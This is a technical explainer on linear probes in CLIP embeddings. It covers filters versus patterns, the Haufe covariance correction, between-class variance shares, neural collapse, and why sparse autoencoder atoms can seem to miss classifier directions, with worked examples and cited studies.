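The first two come from the data alone, and the last two are rows of actual heads. If both classes are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_w$ and equally common, a classifier that uses direction $w$ with the best threshold has accuracy

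$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\Delta\mu}{2\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_w\,w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator measures how far apart the class means are along $w$, and the denominator measures the scatter. The linear discriminant maximises this ratio.

Two dimensions are enough to separate the candidates. Suppose that

$$\Sigma_w = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

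The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so it carries no class information by itself. For example, the first coordinate could reflect both the kind of animal and the lighting, while the second reflects almost only the lighting. Multiplying $\Delta\mu$ by the inverse of $\Sigma_w$ gives a vector proportional to (1, −0.9). The discriminant uses the second coordinate to estimate the noise in the first and subtracts it. This reduces the variance of the score from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the distance between the class means at 1, so accuracy rises from 69% to 87%. The cosine similarity between the discriminant and the mean difference is $1/\sqrt{1.81}$, or about 0.74.

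Under the same Gaussian assumption, the weights of an unregularised logistic regression converge to the discriminant direction as the data grow. An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, moves the probe towards the mean difference. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) notes that L2 regularisation corresponds to adding Gaussian noise to the inputs. Noise of variance $\lambda$ adds $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of $\Sigma_w$, which turns the discriminant in the example into $(1+\lambda, -0.9)$. The table scales this vector so that its first entry is 1, and adds an invented text direction:

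| Direction | Weights | Cosine with mean difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 69% |
| Discriminant | (1, −0.9) | 0.74 | 87% |
| Discriminant with $\lambda = 1$ | (1, −0.45) | 0.91 | 79% |
| Discriminant with $\lambda = 9$ | (1, −0.09) | 1.00 | 71% |
| Text direction | (0.3, 1) | 0.29 | 55% |

Even on fixed embeddings, a probe's direction changes with the penalty, so a pair of classes has no single probe direction. Here the penalty only reduces accuracy, because the covariance is known exactly. With few labelled images, it often improves accuracy because the estimate of the noise is unreliable.

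The text direction has a cosine of −0.43 with the discriminant but still classifies better than chance. Its accuracy depends on its dot product with the mean difference being positive and large compared with the scatter along the text direction.

### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers met this problem earlier. They train linear classifiers on EEG or fMRI recordings, then use the weights to locate a signal in the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed why this can mislead in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In one of their examples, the first channel records the signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights (1, −1), so the second channel gets as large a weight as the first even though it contains no signal.

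Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter. We multiply the data by it to obtain a score. The pattern is how the data change when the signal changes, and in this example it is (1, 0). A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else, so its entries depend on the noise as well as the signal. *Learning how to explain neural networks* argues that the noise largely determines a linear model's weight vector, since the weights must be orthogonal to any distractor they cancel.

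A pattern can be computed from a filter. For one score $s = w\cdot x$, the formula of Haufe and colleagues is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{w^\top \Sigma_x w} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the data, including the differences between classes. This is the result of regressing each coordinate of the embedding on the score. In the two-dimensional example with equal class sizes, the difference between the means adds 0.25 to the variance of the first coordinate. The correction for the discriminant is then

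$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.9\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.44\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad a = \frac{1}{0.44}\begin{pmatrix}0.44\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The weight on the second coordinate disappears, and the pattern equals the mean difference. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) states more generally that, for unregularised linear discriminant analysis, the correction completely removes suppressor variables, which contain no class information but help cancel noise.

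The result does not extend to every head. A head that uses only the first coordinate, with weights (1, 0), has a filter equal to the mean difference. Its pattern is (1, 0.72), because embeddings with a high score also tend to have a high second coordinate. The weights do not cancel the effect of lighting, so the score varies with lighting and the pattern includes it. For the regularised discriminant with $\lambda = 1$, the pattern is (1, 0.53). *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) traces this to the formula, in which the pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions they produce. The pattern shows how embeddings vary with the head's score, so it is a poor indicator of the class whenever the score is. Haufe and colleagues advise checking a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern for the same reason.

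They tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and random noise 30%. The filters had average correlations with the true pattern of 0.44 without regularisation, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. The corrected patterns all had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99, and they varied much less between datasets. The covariance between each channel and the class label matched the true pattern as well as the corrected patterns did, so someone with labels can use the difference of class means without training a classifier.

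Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same contrast in image classifiers rather than in CLIP. They inserted a known concept into images, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, and took the resulting change in a network's activations as the concept's true direction. They then estimated that direction from labelled images using the weights of a linear classifier and, separately, the difference of means. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, while the classifier weights better separated images with and without the concept. Rescaling the activations brought the weights closer to the true direction, but never closer than the difference of means.

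The filter and the pattern are parallel only if $w$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma_x$. This holds for every $w$ if the embeddings vary equally in all directions, which is one meaning of the uniformity discussed above. Trained CLIP embeddings are far from uniform in this sense, so the distinction between filter and pattern matters for them.

### Why low cosine similarity does not prove a miss

An atom describes how the SAE's reconstruction changes when its latent changes, so atoms are comparable to patterns. The rows of a classification head are filters. The rows of the SAE's encoder, which multiply the embedding to produce the latents, are roughly filters too.

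Searching for an SAE atom with high cosine similarity to a class's row in the head compares a pattern with a filter, so it can miss a class that the SAE has found. In the example, an atom that matches the mean difference perfectly has a similarity of only 0.74 with the best classifier. If we shrink the second coordinate, which is a copy of the noise, to a tenth of its size, the best classifier must scale it back up and becomes proportional to (1, −9). Its accuracy is still 87%, but its similarity to the perfect atom falls to 0.11. A researcher using a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly report that the SAE had missed the class.

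A dictionary can also preserve the mean difference but lose information the classifier needs. One that contains the atom (1, 0) and discards the faint second coordinate preserves the mean difference exactly, but the classifier can no longer use that coordinate to cancel the noise. Even a classifier refitted to these reconstructions would reach only 69% accuracy.

We can make the comparison fairer by applying the covariance correction to the head before comparing it with atoms. The matrix version of the theorem assumes that there are no more scores than dimensions and that the scores are linearly independent. A head with 1,000 classes on 768 dimensions violates this, so it is simpler to correct one difference $w_a - w_c$ at a time. The result also depends on the images used to estimate $\Sigma_x$. A covariance from photos of two dog breeds describes what distinguishes the breeds, while one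 from all of ImageNet also includes the differences between dogs and trucks. Several atoms may share a class, and their latents may be correlated, in which case no single atom has to match the pattern.

None of this affects an atom's contribution to a class score, which is still $w_c\cdot a_j$ per unit of its latent. An atom with low cosine similarity to $w_c$ can have a large effect on the score if both vectors are long or the latent is very active.

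### How text-derived and trained heads diverge

A trained head uses whatever separates the classes in its training images. If most photos of one class share a background, the background is part of $\Delta\mu$, and neither the discriminant nor a probe can distinguish it from the object. A text direction does not depend on those images, but it has faults that come from the captions and the language.

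Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, compared text heads with trained heads on ImageNet for several CLIP models. They trained SAEs on the final class token and looked for latents that contributed unusually strongly to confident predictions on images from the wrong class. They found more than 220 failures of four kinds: words with two meanings (such as "crane"), compound nouns (such as "Egyptian cat"), writing in the image, and spurious correlations. They also measured how well each head separated images of a class from these distractors. Text heads were more robust than trained heads to spurious correlations, but much worse with ambiguous words and writing. More detailed prompts helped, especially with writing.

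The choice of test images probably widened both differences. The search for failures used text-based predictions, so it was bound to find weak points of text heads. The spurious correlations included 50 previously known artefacts of ImageNet, which a head trained on ImageNet is most likely to have learned. Still, the direction of the result fits the earlier finding that CLIP's linear probe lost its advantage over the zero-shot head on renditions of ImageNet classes.

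Dreyer and colleagues also studied a medical case, with a CLIP model for skin lesions called WhyLesion-CLIP. They trained a linear head to distinguish melanoma from other lesions in the ISIC 2019 dataset. Two of the most influential SAE latents for "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink hue in the background. To test whether the head really relied on colour, they added red to the test images:

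| Head | Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy with added red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | melanoma | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Ordinary | other lesions | 68.1% | 82.8% |

The shift towards "not melanoma" in both groups shows that the head used the hue as evidence. That error would be dangerous for a patient with melanoma and reddened skin.

Dreyer and colleagues' remedy uses a pattern to change a filter. They estimated the direction of the red hue by comparing embeddings where its latent was strongly active with embeddings where it was weakly active, then trained a new head on embeddings with random amounts of this direction added. With the new head, adding red reduced melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. This works because random movement along a vector $v$ adds a multiple of $vv^\top$ to the within-class covariance in the discriminant formula. As that multiple grows, the discriminant's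 dot product with $v$ approaches zero.

This case shows that a trained head can rely heavily on a spurious cue, but it compares two trained heads, so the evidence that text heads rely less on such cues comes from the ImageNet experiment. The SAE was useful in the medical case because it represented something unrelated to the disease. A dictionary that preserves everything a trained head uses will also preserve its shortcuts.

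### Absent from the embedding or unreachable by captions

When a zero-shot head fails, the embedding may lack the information, or it may contain it along a direction that the text embeddings do not pick out. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, distinguished between these explanations for failures to tell left from right, which CLIP models are known to confuse. They tested ten encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP 2 models, on photographs in which the same two objects appear in different arrangements.

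Each encoder received two photographs of the same objects and one caption that said which object was on the left. The encoders matched the caption to the correct photograph 50.2% of the time on average, about the same as guessing, so their captions were useless for this task. A linear probe on the photographs' embeddings reached between 65% and 94% accuracy. Accuracy rose to between 77% and 99% when the probe used half the difference between a photograph's embedding and that of its mirror image. This subtraction removes everything that mirroring leaves unchanged, such as what the objects are, and keeps what distinguishes left from right.

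The information was therefore present but could not be accessed with ordinary captions. The difference between the text embeddings for "left" and "right" had a cosine similarity of at most 0.079 in absolute value with the direction that separates the images, compared with typically about 0.04 for two random directions in 512 dimensions. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also applied the accuracy formula given above to the measured means and covariances. It predicted the observed accuracies for the text directions with an average error of 1.6 points, and it predicted 93.5% for the linear discriminant. The 93.5% figure assumes a Gaussian model, and most of the probes on whole embeddings had lower accuracy.

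Better wording did not solve the problem. The text space is large enough, since some combination of the 128 directions in which captions vary most orders the photographs correctly 69% to 97% of the time. But real captions don't seem to produce that combination. The best of 22 phrasings scored between 48% and 56%, and a search through a million captions left nine of the ten encoders near chance. For the tenth, a convolutional CLIP model, the search found a pair of captions that reached a median of 68% on held-out images. The direction between these two captions was still almost perpendicular to the image-side direction, with an average absolute cosine of 0.055. Two filters can therefore both be useful even when their cosine similarity is low, and the accuracy formula is a better guide.

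The result was different for artificial images. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou pasted two objects onto a plain background and rotated their arrangement in steps of 90 degrees, without rotating the objects themselves. A probe on the embedding distinguished almost perfectly between objects side by side and objects one above the other. However, it identified which object was on which side only at chance level, or slightly above chance for one encoder, and nonlinear classifiers did no better. A simple calculation on the patch vectors identified the full arrangement in 81% to 99% of cases, so the information was lost when the encoder combined its patches into one vector. Probes also failed on cluttered photographs, so the presence of left-right information in the patch vectors is established only for clean pictures of two objects.

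No dictionary trained on the final embedding can recover what the encoder lost when it combined the patches. If the embedding does encode left and right, an SAE may preserve or discard that direction. The zero-shot head will perform at chance either way, so only a probe would detect the difference.

Training CLIP on captions that state a spatial relation doesn't necessarily let text prompts classify that relation. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on about 374,000 annotated images, raising the share of captions that stated a true spatial relation to as much as 100%. Zero-shot accuracy averaged 50.0%, with no upward trend. Even when every caption stated a relation, the text embeddings for "left" and "right" had a cosine similarity of 0.987. They suggest that the contrastive loss never has to separate two words that occur in nearly identical contexts. That cannot be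 the whole explanation, because accuracy stayed near chance even when they put the exact left-right counterpart of each example into its batch. Earlier work with other models and data got small improvements from such training, so larger or different training sets might still work.

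## How much of the variance carries label information

An SAE's loss depends on how much variance its reconstructions miss, so a class distinction that accounts for 1% of the variance has little influence on training. The label-relevant variance is the variance that comes from differences between class means. Its size depends on the encoder, the choice of labels, and the images measured.

### Between-class and within-class variance

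Suppose each image belongs to one of $K$ equally common classes. Let $\mu$ be the mean of all embeddings and $\mu_{c}$ the mean of class $c$. The covariance of the embeddings is then the sum of two matrices:

$$\Sigma_x = \Sigma_b + \Sigma_w,\qquad \Sigma_b = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top$$

The between-class covariance $\Sigma_b$ describes how the class means scatter around the overall mean, and $\Sigma_w$ is the within-class covariance from the previous section. The trace of a covariance matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, adds up the variance of all coordinates. The label-relevant share of the variance is therefore

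$$R = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_b}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_x}$$

$R$ is 1 if the images within each class all have the same embedding and the classes differ, and 0 if all classes have the same mean.

The same embeddings have a different $R$ for every set of labels. Suppose the total variance is 1 and comes from four independent sources (invented numbers). The category of object contributes 0.50, the variant within a category (such as the model of aircraft or the breed of dog) contributes 0.10, colour contributes 0.05, and everything else contributes 0.35. The shares are then:

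| Labels | Images | Label-relevant share |
|---|---|---|
| Category | all | 50% |
| Variant | all | 60% |
| Variant | aircraft only | 20% |
| Colour | all | 5% |

Splitting classes into finer ones can't lower the share of variance between classes on the same images, because differences between the means of the finer classes add to those between the original classes. However, people usually test fine distinctions on narrow datasets, which lack the large differences between broad categories. *LiteEmbed* (2026) measured such differences in CLIP for 75 classes from five broad groups: dogs, cats, vehicles, food and buildings. Along the direction of greatest variance, classes from different groups were on average 5.02 times as far apart as classes from the same group. The finer differences were in directions with less variance.

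For embeddings of length 1, we can calculate $R$ from cosine similarities. If $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average similarity within a class and $s_{\text{all}}$ is the average over all pairs, then

$$R = 1 - \frac{1-s_{\text{same}}}{1-s_{\text{all}}}$$

For example, averages of 0.7 and 0.5 give a share of 40%. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) lists this quantity as "class separation" among existing measures of how tightly classes cluster.

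Having few images per class inflates the share. With five images per class, even randomly assigned labels give an $R$ of about 20%, because the mean of five embeddings differs from the overall mean by chance. A reported share therefore needs either many images per class or a comparison with shuffled labels.

### Three measurements and what they can hide

The trace ratio $R$ measures how much label-relevant variance there is. To find where it lies, we can divide the embedding space into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by variance. We can then calculate how much weight a classification head puts on each component, or measure a classifier's accuracy using only the top or bottom components.

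These measurements can disagree even in two dimensions. In the earlier example of a classifier that cancels noise, the class means differ by 1 in the first coordinate, and both coordinates have a within-class variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The between-class variance is 0.25 out of a total of 2.25, so $R$ is 11%. The principal components and the best linear classifier for this example give:

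| | Share of all variance | Share of between-class variance | Share of squared head weight | Accuracy with this component alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top component | 90% | 57% | 1% | 61% |
| Bottom component | 10% | 43% | 99% | 84% |

Both components together give 87%. The top component contains more of the difference between the classes, but also most of the noise.

The trace ratio does not reflect this because it does not depend on how the within-class variation is correlated. If the correlation in the example were 0 instead of 0.9, $R$ would still be 11%, but the best possible accuracy would fall from 87% to 69%. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* also describes a measure called fuzziness, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_b^{\dagger}\Sigma_w)$, where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse. It includes within-class variation only along directions in which the class means differ,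 so variation in other directions does not affect it. But it equals 4 in both versions of the example, so, like the trace ratio, it does not reflect the accuracy gained by cancelling noise.

$R$ also doesn't reflect changes of scale, since it would stay the same if the between-class and within-class variance both halved. *Mint* (2025) found that corrupting images makes their CLIP embeddings more similar, whether or not the images belong to the same class, and that this is closely linked to a loss of accuracy.

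The head's weight on component $v_i$ is $\|\tilde W v_i\|^2$, where $\tilde W$ is the centred head. Embeddings may hardly vary along a component with a large weight. Multiplying the weight by the component's variance $\lambda_i$ corrects for this, since the total variance of the centred logits is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,\|\tilde W v_i\|^2$$

In the example, the bottom component accounts for 88% of the score's variance. Even this corrected measure does not show whether the score is right, because a head that relies on backgrounds has large score variance along background directions.

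Accuracy with selected components is a more direct measure of label information, but it depends on how we run the test. If we keep the original head, we measure what that head can still use, so we have to train a new one to find out what information remains. If two components carry the same class information, removing either one has little effect, and we might wrongly conclude that neither matters. We should also state how many components each half contains, because 10% of the variance can be spread over most of the dimensions.

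### Neural collapse

Supervised training can bring the label-relevant share close to 100%. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of convolutional network on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They continued training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly, and tracked the vectors that enter the classification head. Four changes occurred together:

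- The within-class variance shrank towards zero.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine similarity of $-1/(K-1)$ between any two.
- The rows of the classification head became proportional to these class means.
- The head's prediction became the class with the nearest mean.

Papyan and colleagues called this neural collapse. In the limit, all three measurements agree. With ten classes, the variance is spread equally over nine directions, and the head uses those same nine. The filter and the pattern also become parallel, so it would be fair to compare a dictionary's atoms with the rows of the head.

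The result applies to the labels used in training and was measured on training images. After complete collapse, a property that varies only within classes accounts for none of the variance, so collapsed embeddings are poorly suited to other tasks. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) trained encoders on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and tested their embeddings on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy was lowest when the within-class variance was zero and highest when it was moderate. Collapse also depends on training choices such as the optimiser, according to *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026).

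### Raw pixels

In pixels, by contrast, the principal components with the most variance can be less useful for classification than those with less. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, calculated the principal components of the pixels in several image datasets. They projected all training and test images onto either the top or the bottom components, then trained a small convolutional network from scratch on the filtered images. On TinyImagenet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the network reached 45% accuracy with the top components, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom components, which held 20%. The two sets overlap, since their shares add up to more than 100%.

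Balestriero and LeCun found that the bottom components did better at every level of filtering they tried, except on datasets whose images have no background. They also derived a measure of how well a linear classifier could predict the labels from the top $k$ components. On datasets without backgrounds, the top 20% of dimensions were enough for a close match between reconstruction and classification. The match was worse for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar images but fewer classes. On TinyImagenet, the match improved only in proportion to $k$.

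An experiment by Balestriero and LeCun suggests that reconstruction error depends little on class information. They trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, adding a classification loss to one autoencoder in each pair. Accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90% at the same reconstruction error.

The variance of natural images falls off very quickly from one component to the next, so the bottom 20% of the variance occupies many more dimensions than the top 90%, and the comparison between them is unequal. The networks could also combine pixels nonlinearly, while a classification head cannot combine the coordinates of an embedding that way. Most importantly, the result is about pixels. An encoder has already discarded or weakened much of the variation in brightness, colour and background, so we can't assume that class information has low variance in its embeddings.

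### The variance of CLIP embeddings

No published study seems to compare the between-class share of variance across CLIP, SigLIP, DINO and supervised encoders on the same labels. There also seems to be no test of CLIP with only its low-variance components, which would parallel the pixel experiment. The available evidence is indirect, but it places CLIP between the two extremes.

CLIP embeddings vary considerably within classes. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, tested encoders on an easy dataset of dogs and cats:

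| Encoder | Zero-shot accuracy | One labelled image per class | 16 labelled images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.6% | 84.2% | 99.7% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | – | 76.2% | 97.3% |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | – | 80.2% | 97.8% |

The embeddings separate dogs from cats almost perfectly along the right direction. But when the classifier has only one example of each class, other differences between the photographs often outweigh the difference in species. Earlier researchers attributed this problem to CLIP's training, which never compares images with each other. Herzog and Wang object that DINOv2 and DINOv3 have the same problem, though they do learn from comparing images. They argue that a general-purpose encoder should represent more than the labels of one dataset.

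They also compared SigLIP with SigLIP 2, which adds an image-only training objective. On ImageNet, the distributions of same-class and different-class similarities were almost identical in the two models, so by the formula for $R$, their label-relevant shares must also be close.

Contrastive training can preserve within-class variation even when the captions are class names. BioCLIP 2 is a CLIP-style model for identifying organisms, trained with captions containing their taxonomic names. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports that variation within species survives in directions orthogonal to the differences between species, so the embeddings do not undergo neural collapse. The paper points out that the number of species far exceeds the embedding's 768 dimensions, whereas theories of collapse usually assume more dimensions than classes.

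On the other hand, the directions with the least variance contribute almost nothing to CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, averaged the covariance matrices of image and text embeddings and removed the directions whose variance fell below a cutoff of about 0.025% of the total. They then measured top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five highest scores. The upper limits on variance in the table follow from the cutoff:

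| Encoder | Directions removed | Variance removed, at most | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 14 of 512 | 0.4% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 164 of 768 | 4% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 118 of 768 | 3% | 92.7% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 185 of 768 | 5% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 85.2% |
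| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 405 of 1,024 | 10% | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.9% |

Removing 164 random directions from ViT-L/14 eliminates about 21% of the variance on average and lowers accuracy by 1.9 points instead of 0.1. This differs from the pixel result, where the low-variance components were more useful. It also fits the earlier account that contrastive training favours features that images share with captions.

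The test is lenient, however, because it measures top-5 accuracy on object categories, which captions tend to mention. The removed directions may matter more for telling left from right or for distinguishing similar aircraft. Grzywaczewski and colleagues call these directions noise, but that description applies only to the tasks they tested. When they estimated the image covariance from ImageNet alone, the images with the strongest components in these directions included many from Marvel films. They suggest this is because ImageNet is older than those films. A direction can therefore have little variance because the images used to estimate the covariance contain few examples of what it represents.

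Keeping only the top components is a harder test, and the results depend on the task. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, reconstructed 512-dimensional CLIP embeddings from 50 components. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.5% on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds. It fell from 81.2% to 78.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and from 6.2% to 3.8% on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photos from automatic cameras. The iWildCam accuracies are too low to be very informative. Since a choice between two classes needs only one direction, the Waterbirds result doesn't imply that 50 components would be enough for ImageNet.

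Some of the variance in those 50 components hurt classification. CLIP often misclassifies images in the Waterbirds dataset that show water birds on land backgrounds or land birds on water backgrounds. After Zhao and colleagues removed components associated with the background, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. So the background is a high-variance feature that affects the zero-shot head even though it isn't part of the label.

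Zhao and colleagues also tested whether CLIP embeddings have preferred directions, after allowing for differences in variance. They compared statistics of the embeddings with those of copies in which they had rotated each embedding at random. Embeddings of ImageNet photographs showed clear structure, while those of random noise images did not. The test uses no labels, so a positive result does not mean the preferred directions correspond to classes. One preferred direction corresponded to butterflies feeding on flowers, which combines an object with an activity and a setting.

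*DEFTS* (2026) tests this more gradually. It projects CLIP image embeddings onto the principal components of text embeddings and assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean. With the most training examples per class, accuracy was 84.2% when the components held 95% of the text variance, 80.4% at 70% and 72.7% at 50%. With the fewest examples, accuracy fell from 67.9% at 95% of the variance to 53.5% at 50%. The text directions with the most variance therefore separate many classes, but those with intermediate variance add more than ten points of accuracy.

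We can also order directions by the head's weights instead of the variance of the data. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) calculated the singular values of ImageNet heads for 39 models, including zero-shot CLIP, fine-tuned CLIP and supervised networks. In all three groups, they could remove the 80% of directions with the smallest singular values without losing substantial accuracy. For a 512-dimensional CLIP model, this leaves about 100 directions to distinguish 1,000 classes. When they removed more, accuracy fell faster for the supervised models.

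Crabbé and colleagues also multiplied each direction's share of the singular values by its average absolute cosine similarity with the image embeddings. In CLIP models trained on large and varied datasets, one direction scored far above the rest. They did not centre the head first, so this direction may largely reflect the component that all text embeddings share. This affects the pruning result less, because including one such direction hardly changes the number of directions needed.

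### Comparisons with encoders trained on images alone

Comparing published CLIP and DINO models does not show what captions contribute, because the models also learned from different images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed this difference. They trained a CLIP model and a DINO model with the same architecture on the same 10 million images for 20 epochs. DINO received no captions and learned by comparing altered copies of each image. Linear probes gave these accuracies:

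| Encoder | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Flowers | Birds (CUB) | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.8% | 90.7% | 78.7% | 52.3% | 74.7% |
| DINO | 66.4% | 92.1% | 80.7% | 43.0% | 54.1% |

Captions made little difference for general categories. For finer distinctions, they helped greatly with cars and birds but not with flowers. A plausible reason for the gain on cars is that online captions often name the make and model, though the experiment did not test this.

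Liu and colleagues also measured cosine similarities on two small sets of images. Unlike probe accuracy, these similarities determine the variance of embeddings of length 1, which is one minus the average similarity between different images. In the first set, each image showed a different letter or number, and the average similarity was 0.713 for CLIP and 0.877 for DINO. The second set showed repeating patterns such as grids and dots, and the average was 0.497 for CLIP and 0.478 for DINO. Differences between characters therefore produced 57% as much variance as differences between patterns in CLIP, but only 24% as much in DINO.

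This is the most direct evidence that captions change how much of the variance carries a given kind of label information. It comes from small, artificial image sets and models trained on far less data than the original CLIP, so the exact percentages may not carry over. Liu and colleagues found the same tendency in photographs. Image pairs that were similar only in CLIP's embeddings often shared an object or written words, while pairs that were similar only in DINO's shared colours or visual style.

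In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions a trained probe needs. They studied three encoders, DINOv2, MAE and iBOT, mainly on estimating the depth of each part of a scene. They did not study CLIP or object classes. They trained a linear probe, calculated the singular vectors of its weights, projected the features onto the top $k$ of these vectors, and passed the projected features through the original probe without retraining it.

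The full probe's depth estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth in 91.6% of cases for DINOv2, 82.0% for iBOT and 60.3% for MAE. MAE kept over 98% of its score with only 32 directions, while DINOv2 needed at least 64. Zhou and colleagues also tested two controls, random directions and the features left after removing the top $k$, and both scored below 18%.

The remaining features score low partly because the probe is fixed. It can use only the directions in its own weights, so removing the strongest ones must lower its score, even if other directions contain the same information. Training a new probe on the remaining features would test whether they do. The experiment also does not establish how much of the features' variance lies in the top directions.

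## Why a reconstruction objective can miss a classifier direction

Researchers can mean four things when they say that an SAE misses a classifier direction, and only some of these affect the classifier. Let $u$ be a unit vector along which two classes differ.

| What is wrong | Effect on a head that reads the reconstructions |
|---|---|
| $u$ lies outside the span of the atoms | Reconstructions cannot vary fully along $u$, so accuracy may fall |
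| No single atom points along $u$ | Not necessarily any |
| Several atoms each supply part of $u$ | Not necessarily any |
| The reconstruction error has a large component along $u$ | Class scores change, so accuracy may fall |

A direction rarely lies outside the span of an SAE's atoms. The span contains every vector we can build by combining any number of atoms, and 512 atoms are enough to span 512 dimensions unless they lie in a smaller subspace. The SAEs in *Prisma* have 64 atoms per dimension. However, an SAE uses only a few atoms for each image, so it may fail to reproduce an embedding even when its atoms span the space.

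Accuracy depends on the reconstruction error along the classifier direction $u$, which the training loss weights the same as error in any other direction. The absence of an atom matching $u$ is weak evidence that the autoencoder lost the direction, because the rows of a head are filters and the atoms are closer to patterns. Sharing the direction among several atoms doesn't by itself reduce accuracy either, since the head uses their sum. Both situations make a classification harder to explain, because no single latent separates the classes.

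### What the loss gains from encoding a direction

Choose any $d$ perpendicular unit vectors $u_1,\dots,u_d$. The average squared error is a sum over these directions:

$$\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat x\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}\left[\big(u_i\cdot(x-\hat x)\big)^2\right]$$

The reconstruction loss term for direction $u_i$ equals the variance $u_i^\top\Sigma_x u_i$ if the SAE always returns the mean along $u_i$, and 0 if it reproduces that coordinate exactly. Encoding a direction therefore lowers the loss by at most the variance along it. The reconstruction error $\hat x-x$ also changes the difference between the logits of classes $a$ and $c$ by $(w_a-w_c)\cdot(\hat x-x)$, which can be large even when the error lies along directions with little variance.

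Dividing by the total variance gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\sum_i s_i\,\mathrm{FVU}_i$$

where $s_i$ is the share of the variance along $u_i$, and $\mathrm{FVU}_i$ is the fraction of that variance which the SAE leaves unexplained. No term is negative, so $\mathrm{FVU}_i$ is at most $\mathrm{FVU}/s_i$. Without further information, this is all that the overall FVU guarantees about one direction. At the FVU of 0.22 that Morelli and colleagues reported for CLIP, a direction must hold more than 22% of the variance before we can rule out that the SAE ignores it.

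Even an SAE with a much better reconstruction score can miss finer distinctions. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE explains 99.78% of the variance in activations for aircraft images, and concludes that the code preserves most of the information, which is right if we measure information by variance. But the code could still be missing a distinction between two similar aircraft that accounts for 0.2% of the variance.

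FVU and L0 together still do not determine whether an SAE preserves a classifier direction. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same L0 while each preserves a linear readout that the other distorts. As an invented example, take the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the two axes as atoms. One SAE returns (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), and another returns (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). Both use one atom per embedding and have a total squared error of 0.25. A head that reads the first coordinate gets the right values only from the first SAE, and a head that reads the second coordinate gets them only from the second. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but to predict which of the two training would produce, we have to look at the variances.

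### A two-axis example

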